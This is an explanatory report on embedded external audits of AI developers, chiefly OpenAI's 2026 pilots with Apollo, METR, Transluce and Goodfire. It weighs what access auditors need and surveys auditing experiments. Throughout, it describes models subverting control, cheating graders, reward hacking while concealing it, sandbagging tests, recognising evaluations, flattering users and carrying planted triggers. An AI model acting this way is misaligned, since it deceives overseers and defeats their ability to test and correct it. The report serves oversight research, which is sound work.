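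Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control of themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control, whether tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

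To answer these questions, Apollo will get relevant code and data sets, and training records that include the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also question checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

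Apollo's interview rules are the most elaborate. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes the finding independently.

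Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for proof in the records it has. If Apollo finds none, it may say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But by asking, Apollo also reveals what it has heard. If only three people knew the monitor was off, OpenAI could narrow down who talked, a risk few engineers would take lightly so soon after the dismissals.

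METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the reward stage of training described above. METR can question checkpoints from the run, read transcripts of what the model did, and see the monitors' records. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

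OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. In October, METR had described a broad survey of misalignment, ideally giving outside researchers the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

Transluce will spend six weeks from early December checking the tests that OpenAI runs on its models for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Disagreements can go up to OpenAI's executives and then to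 the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, at least one of which it will see. The committee will receive the complete report, so someone with authority at OpenAI will know if Transluce finds a dangerous internal model, but the public won't. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face attack arose before release. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

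Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. It will analyse models during training to help OpenAI monitor and debug them, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Thezvi thinks this resembles contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A group that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards, much like an accountant who audits a company while selling it consulting.

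The main engagements of 2026 compare as follows. The developer chose the evaluator in all of them.

| Engagement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly what the model can do | The model, with its reasoning, through an API | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR's report on four developers | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | Internal models and non-public information | No approval of the public report, but redactions and silent exit |
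| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to an employee's | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control | Selected models, code and training records; chosen staff | Redactions; staff statements need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Redactions |
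| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and safety documents | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models and their internals | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |

METR's access at OpenAI has improved since June, when it had only API access and some answers to its questions. But the same evaluator has much broader rights at Anthropic. METR's skills can't explain that difference, so the developers' preferences probably do.

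### Was this what Altman promised?

On 12 September, after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and nobody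 could tell him why they had to after Altman's promise.

Thezvi makes what may be the most damaging criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had said in September that it wanted this kind of check. According to Constantin, OpenAI's list of topics for assessors included whether staff had kept to the conditions of a safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The list also included whether training rewards deception, which Apollo's first question largely covers.

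OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

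The critics are right about the pledge, since a visitor who can talk only to approved colleagues doesn't have an employee's access. That doesn't make the assessments worthless. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, called METR's scope extremely narrow but still thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. Thezvi was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily.

Because nobody was forcing OpenAI to accept outside testing, evaluators also had little to bargain with. In its September article, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted much less. It may have judged, sensibly, that it would learn more from four months inside OpenAI than from refusing. Any evaluator that refused would have lost the work to a more flexible competitor, as an accounting firm might.

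In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state can now ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over documents, which none of the four assessors can do.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions. They have not settled the details.

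## What auditors need to see, from training data to annotator instructions

Evaluators spent much of 2026 negotiating with developers over what they could see. How much a refusal hinders them depends on the question they want to answer. Auditors can answer some questions by testing the finished model, but they could test it for years without answering others.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100,000. An auditor with black-box access sends it 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind that users write. Each prompt has a 0.99999 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. The auditor has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault even once. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs *n* prompts, where

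1 − 0.99999^*n* = 0.95.

That comes to about 300,000 prompts. If users send the model 10 million prompts a day, they will encounter the fault about 100 times a day.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor who finds no faults in *n* random tests can say with 95% confidence only that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, thirty times the real rate in this example.

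An auditor can easily send 300,000 prompts, but somebody has to recognise the bad answers, which would take one person 5,000 hours at a minute per answer. An automated grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand would raise about 300 false alarms, while the auditor should expect only three real faults. The prompts must also resemble real use, because short English questions won't reveal a fault that appears only in Welsh or only after hours of conversation.

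Hidden triggers are even harder to find. Someone could plant text in the training data that teaches a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular code of six letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such codes, so 300,000 random guesses would have roughly one chance in 7,000 of including the right one. An auditor who could search the training data might find the code, because an odd string would keep appearing beside bad answers. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think some planted triggers would remain very hard to find through black-box tests even if evaluators had the full data set.

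Inside information can also greatly reduce the number of questions an auditor needs to ask. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only about one family of pesticides, which comes up in one prompt in 1,000, and that one in 100 of its answers to those prompts is dangerous. An auditor who learns from the developer's own test results that the problem lies with pesticides needs about 300 questions on them for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, instead of about 300,000 ordinary prompts.

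### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need two kinds of access beyond black-box access. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it handles a prompt) and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Grey-box access, which lies between black-box and white-box, gives auditors some of the internals, for instance the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text.

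They argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and have to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding planted triggers and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

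A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge often remains, and researchers have almost entirely undone that training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can therefore see what someone who stole it could get out of it, instead of only the refusals they would see by sending prompts.

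White-box auditors can also calculate gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such a search on a model with public weights and then trying the results on the closed models. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Outsiders can therefore do some of this work without the developer's permission.

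They add that a finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. This is true, but white-box methods can't rule out faults in a large model either, and they concede that nobody has worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that benefits from deeper access. Their more modest conclusion, that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had, is hard to dispute.

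### Training data

Training data shows what a model could have learned, and sometimes where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also check the data for test questions, since a model trained on them may score well by remembering the answers.

Auditors can learn much less from the data about how the model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the training method and its settings. An auditor who finds instructions for making a nerve agent in the data doesn't know whether the model will repeat them, and even if the auditor finds none, the model may have pieced them together from chemistry textbooks.

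In principle, an auditor could trace an answer back to the training examples that influenced it. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways of estimating how an answer would change if the developer had left some examples out. The most accurate way is to retrain the model without them. One method of this kind trains more than 100,000 networks, which is infeasible for a large language model.

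A method that needs less computing stores a compressed record of how each example affected the model's weights. With 60 billion passages and 16,384 numbers for each, the records would fill about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Producing them would take roughly as much computing as one pass of training over all the data. In mid-2024 nobody had tried this on the largest models, and Cheng and colleagues thought it would take two to five years to make it efficient and accurate. It was already more plausible for fine-tuning data, which contains far fewer examples. A plain search for passages that resemble the model's answer takes much less computing, but the most similar passage isn't necessarily the one that influenced the model most.

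A developer can summarize its training data truthfully and still mislead an auditor. It might state that only 0.01% of the text concerns dangerous biology. If the model trained on 10 trillion words, that is a billion words, or 10,000 long books. It might also describe its filters in detail but omit that it later added text generated by another model. An auditor who can draw random samples and run searches is much harder to mislead, but Charnock and colleagues include the right to query the data only in their most complete level of disclosure.

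### Alignment code, reward models and graders

An auditor reads alignment code to learn what the developer rewarded and how strongly. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 ranked posts using a formula that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Its data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

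An outsider scrolling through Facebook might have noticed many angry posts but could hardly have worked out the factor of five, which an auditor could have found in the code. The auditor would also have needed data on real use to learn that angry posts were often false.

A reward model consists of a large set of numbers, so its code shows little about which answers it favours. The auditor has to give it pairs of answers that differ in one respect and compare the scores. If a confident answer scores one point higher than an equally accurate hesitant one, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the confident answer is about 73%, under the formula commonly used to fit scores to raters' choices. This is a black-box test, but outsiders can't run it because they never have access to the reward model.

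Other graders are ordinary programs, which an auditor can read for loopholes. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could tell from the outputs alone that the model cheated. To find out whether training had rewarded similar shortcuts, an auditor would need the graders and the training transcripts.

Nobody can predict a model's behaviour from the training code alone, because it also depends on the data and on how training happened to go. A developer could also hand over the current code when an older version was used to train the model, or leave out the settings that determine how much each reward counts. The auditor therefore needs records that link a particular checkpoint to the code, settings and data used to train it. Developers have a commercial reason to resist, because the training procedure is, according to Cen and Alur, arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI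 product.

### Annotator instructions and rubrics

Annotator instructions come closest to showing what the developer wanted. This can matter legally, because much of US law considers intent when assigning blame, and an auditor can't infer intent from a finished model. A developer that told annotators to reward false reassurance is in a different position from one whose annotators did so against its instructions.

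Auditors need to see the ratings as well as the instructions, because the instructions don't show what the raters did. Suppose a developer told raters to ignore tone, and an auditor takes 400 rated pairs in which both answers were equally accurate. In 240 of them (60%), the raters chose the more confident answer. If tone had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such checks. The raters must not have followed the instruction, which was sensible, so rewriting it probably won't fix the model.

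Auditors also need to know who the raters were. Casper and colleagues note that if a developer used an unrepresentative group, an auditor has a clue about which social biases to test for.

Official guidelines are easy to polish before an audit. The real instructions may be in supervisors' messages, answers to raters' questions, or a contractor's rule about who gets more work. Raters who lose shifts for disagreeing with their colleagues will learn to agree with them, regardless of the guidelines. An auditor would want to see every dated version of the guidelines and a random sample of the ratings, and to talk with some of the raters. Auditing is easier when a second language model does the rating, because the auditor can rerun it with the same rubric and see how it scores.

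### Weights and checkpoints

An auditor with the weights can find out what a model could do without its safeguards, and one who also has checkpoints can find out when a behaviour appeared. If a model deceives users in 2% of tests before the reward stage and 15% afterwards, that stage probably caused the increase, though the auditor can't tell from the checkpoints which reward was responsible.

Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and testing with access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. But besides the weights, an AI product contains filters, tools and standing instructions to the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter can change the risk considerably even if the weights stay the same. An accurate finding about the weights may therefore not hold for the product, or may stop holding when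 the product changes.

Developers can also choose which model the auditor sees. A company may have research models, previews for partners and versions made for particular customers. An audit of the best-behaved one can be correct and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". They want auditors to check that the tested model matches the one customers use.

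In deeper audits, they would also have auditors account for the developer's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work, and its disclosed training runs and customer use add up to 70, the auditor would ask about the other 30, which might be idle time or an undisclosed model.

### Internal logs, safety decisions and interviews

Logs of internal use show what models do in ordinary work, when they have less reason to suspect a test. GPT-5.5 often suspected one when Apollo questioned it. Auditors can also use logs to check whether monitoring worked and whether staff followed the rules. But logs omit anything nobody recorded, and they can't show how a model would behave in situations it hasn't encountered.

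It matters a great deal who chooses the dates to audit. If monitoring failed on 12 days last year, an auditor who checks 30 days at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one failure, but if the developer picks the 30 days, the chance may be zero.

Records of safety decisions help an auditor establish whether the developer followed its own rules. The auditor can check who approved a release, which test results the approvers had seen and whether anyone objected. These records don't show that the model is safe, since a careful committee can be wrong. Brundage and colleagues value them partly because they help the auditor decide how far to trust everything else. For example, an auditor has less reason to trust a reassuring test report if its writer was under pressure to meet a release date.

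People who expect an audit may leave objections out of the minutes. Interviews can reveal those objections, as they might have done at Boeing. But interviewees can misremember or know only their own part of the company, and a developer that chooses the interviewees, as OpenAI does for Apollo, can influence the result.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a developer refuses access to evidence without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the developer's claim. Accountants do something similar when a client withholds records. This rule would leave developers with less to gain from showing auditors only favorable evidence. However, an auditor that depends on the developer to invite it back might hesitate to apply it.

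### Tracing flattery to its source

Suppose users complain that a model agrees with them too readily. An auditor writes 1,000 questions with known answers and asks each one twice, first neutrally and then with a wrong answer stated as the user's opinion. The model gets 900 right when asked neutrally. It switches to the user's wrong answer on 270 of those 900, or 30%, give or take three percentage points.

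The auditor didn't need inside access to find that rate. If the audit only checks a claim that the model gives in to users less than 10% of the time, the claim is false and the audit is complete.

To find out why a model agrees with users at the expense of accuracy, an auditor needs to see both the rubric and the ratings. The developer may have told raters to prefer answers that "respect the user's view", in which case it asked for the behaviour, perhaps without foreseeing it. Or it may have told them to put accuracy first, and the ratings may show that they preferred agreement anyway. In that case the developer failed to check their work.

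The auditor can then find out from the reward code how much agreement counted. Suppose the code adds an accuracy score to a user-approval score multiplied by a weight *w*. A correct answer that contradicts the user gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval. A flattering answer that hedges its way round the facts gets 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. Training favours the flattering answer when

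0.5 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.3*w*,

which is true whenever *w* is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.3 the correct answer wins by 0.89 to 0.77, and at 0.7 the flattering answer wins by 1.13 to 1.01. If the developer raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 before the last training run, the auditor has a likely cause, even if the rubric was blameless.

Checkpoints from before and after the change would help confirm the finding. Decision records might show whether staff had measured the flattery and released the model anyway, which would make the finding much more serious.

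Casper and colleagues suggest a white-box test for a related problem, in which a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor trains a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier can't, this is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers than any set of examples of untailored answers.

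The test is less useful when it shows that a model registers a user's politics, because the model may still ignore them. It would also fail in the flattery example, where the user states an opinion in the prompt and the model has to register it to reply.

### Published scales of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels:

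| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, reasoning traces, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, filters switched off | Adds fine-tuning and probabilities of outputs | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator sets |
| Training data | Excluded sources, dangerous topics included, areas that safety training covered | Same as AL1 | Detailed breakdown and how the developer selected the data |
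| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Very large gains, or when a release depends on the results |

They designed the levels partly because the EU Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. They interpret AL1 as the minimum the Code accepts and AL2 as the state of the art, though they admit that others could read it differently. They think developers could offer AL2 now. Auditors have sometimes had less than AL1 access, as when Apollo and the UK AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

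More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. An evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities can estimate how likely it is to begin a dangerous answer to a particular prompt, so they need fewer samples in a short evaluation. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the kinds of access are interchangeable, and evaluators with deeper access usually need more time to use it.

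Their tables don't mention reward models or the instructions to raters. They wrote the scale for tests of dangerous abilities, which focus more on what a model can do than on why. An auditor investigating flattery could have everything listed under AL3 and still not know what the developer had asked its raters to reward.

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a whole company, including whether it is hiding something.

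| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through queries, some internal documents, written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment |
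| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, part of the training data, decision records, staff | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals, training data, any process or decision | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion |
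| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

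At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that a three-week test found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Readers could easily take too much from this, because a clean test proves little about rare faults. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such reviews as audits. Including them still seems sensible as long as developers publish the level, but a company could easily advertise an AAL-1 review as an independent audit without mentioning the level.

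The scale also addresses who pays auditors and who chooses them. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams and probably some government involvement. On this view, even deep access is not enough for high confidence if the auditor's income depends on the developer.

### When testing the finished system is enough

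While lobbying over the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than getting access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the finished model's answers are evidence about the system people will use. The same training data, training procedure or model design can lead to many different models, so a fault in the data, procedure or design may not appear in the model that the public uses.

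Black-box tests also expose fewer trade secrets and let auditors try situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test works on different developers' models and still works after a developer changes its design, so a regulator can compare results across companies and over time. Black-box tests also don't require specialists, who are scarce, to read each company's code.

Cen and Alur go too far in claiming that black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. They assume that an AI system, unlike a human recruiter, can't hide a prejudice when an auditor is watching. GPT-5.5's ability to recognise tests makes this assumption doubtful for the latest models. A developer could also give the auditor a different version from the one it sells, and the auditor would need inside information to rule this out.

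A useful approach is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which someone first decides what to presume and how much evidence would overturn that presumption. Suppose the law allows at most one dangerous answer in 100,000, and an auditor finds none in 10,000 random tests. The model passes if the law presumes that it complies, because the auditor has found no evidence against it. But if the law presumes that the model doesn't comply, it fails, because the developer would need about 300,000 random tests without a dangerous answer to show compliance at 95% confidence.

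The same evidence thus leads to opposite verdicts depending on who bears the burden of proof, so legislators have to decide who bears it. Once they have set the presumption and the tolerable risk of error, auditors can work out what further access they need. If 300,000 tests are impractical, for example, auditors have a reason to ask for probabilities or the developer's own results.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need to see the whole training process, and they would add access only as the audit question requires. Their position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the titles of the two papers suggest. The two groups disagree mainly about the starting point, since Casper and colleagues would give auditors deep access whenever the stakes call for close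 scrutiny.

For many claims, it is better to examine the finished system. For example, an auditor can measure whether an employer's hiring software passes women at a lower rate than men by looking at its decisions. A well-written rubric wouldn't excuse a bad result, and might even lead the auditor to judge it too leniently. But if a developer claims that it never rewarded deception in training, or that it followed its own release rules, the auditor has to see the training material or the records.

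Recent experiments partly support this division. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that more queries and computing power helped simulated auditors measure unfairness more than deeper access did, but deeper access helped more with catching developers who falsified a model's answers.

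## Experiments on how access changes what auditors find

Researchers can measure how much access matters by building a model with a known fault and seeing which auditors, given different levels of access, find it. In a real audit nobody knows the model's faults beforehand, so it is hard to tell what auditors missed because they were refused access.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

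To compare many levels of access, Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer one audit question from whatever the auditor can see. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was, since a larger probe needs more computing power. They scored a probe for every combination and drew curves through the combinations that scored the same. If a curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, auditors can make up for shallower access with more queries.

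At the shallowest level, the probe had access only to the model's answers. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind each answer. The levels after that covered the hidden layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation, starting with the one closest to the output.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated how much more often a yes-or-no model accepted people from one group than from another. The researchers trained 1,650 tiny models for this. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (on a gap that runs from 0 to 1), as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. If each group's acceptance rate is about a half, a sample of 50 people from each gives an estimate with a standard error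 of

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1,

and the auditor can get that down to 0.01 by sampling 5,000 from each.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while still looking plausible. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a falsified response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe given only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The total was about 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable.

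Cen and Alur's case for black-box audits therefore depends on the developer returning the system's real answers. But an auditor without inside access might catch this kind of forgery by buying the product anonymously and sending it the same queries.

For the third task, the probe had to recognise lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. It learned from transcripts labelled as honest or lying, and the score works as in the manipulation task:

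| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, with or without word probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for one missing hidden layer. After that layer, each additional one added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer that showed auditors one layer would have given them most of the benefit. From the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A legal minimum for access based on one of these models might not suit the other.

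These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which someone had instructed the model to lie. On other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the score fell to about 0.5, and deeper access lowered it slightly, possibly because the probe had learned details peculiar to its training examples. The lower scores are probably a better guide to real audits, because auditors rarely have labelled examples of the lies they are looking for.

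Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent all audits, and a better probe might do more with the same resources. They also left out weights and training data, so their exchange rates don't cover much of the material developers are most reluctant to share.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human auditors with what they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores from the graders used in training without doing what the developer wanted. The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective.

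*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that could only send queries did not find it, while access to the weights and training data led to success. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that the objective could be recovered with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features a person can often interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

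People often cite this game as evidence for deep access, but it is weak evidence because only four teams took part. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, such as bad luck, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with only queries. The game also can't show how much the training data contributed, because the auditors who had the data also had the weights. A fair test would need one team with the data but not the weights, and another with the weights but not the data.

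### Automated auditors

A team of people can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents, which can start afresh each time, as auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools and had it audit the model from Anthropic's game. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

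At a 13% success rate per run, 22 independent runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one correct answer. Someone would still have to tell it apart from the wrong ones, which is difficult when all of them come with plausible evidence.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or inventing citations. They then trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, since a real auditor who sent a developer ten accusations, nine of them false, would probably lose credibility.

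With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second model to write many varied prompts. One of these had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, and it raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than this, and their value depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour:

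| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Best black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | 46.9% success instead of 40.2% | 86.6% success |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About the same | Modest gains |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | Almost no gain |

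This result may not count against deep access, because the agent could chat with the model in every condition, so extra tools hurt only by distracting it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents misused tools or chased false leads from them. On a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, the white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have followed the clue. The experiment measures what Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, could do with the access, and a better auditor might gain more from it.

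The "black-box" tools also included access that a customer of an AI product may not get, because a developer can refuse to let outsiders write the first words of the model's answer or use the model outside its chat format. An auditor with only the public product would have been closer to the 35.5%.

The table suggests that training records could also help auditors choose their tools. An auditor who knew how a behaviour had entered a model could pick the tools that work for that kind of training. The agents in this experiment had to choose without that information.

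### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AISI's game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also tested whether auditors raise false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

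In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. They were right about one of the five models, whereas guessing would have got two or three right on average. They thought each of the three honest models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and concluded that the only model fit for release was one of the two sandbaggers. They would have made somewhat better predictions by following a tool that read the activations, but they didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

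For the second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. They did not yet know their first-phase results. Training on a single correct answer made one of the sandbagging models perform much better, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they lowered their estimate for the other sandbagging model, which they had caught in the first phase, from 93% to 49%. Their final score was two out of five.

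The auditors ran out of time before they could train that second model on the hacking test where it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that they would probably have caught it if they had done this training. This supports the view that auditors with deeper access need more time to use it. The comparison between the phases is also hard to interpret, because the auditors had both more access and more hours in the second one, and one extra correct verdict could easily be luck.

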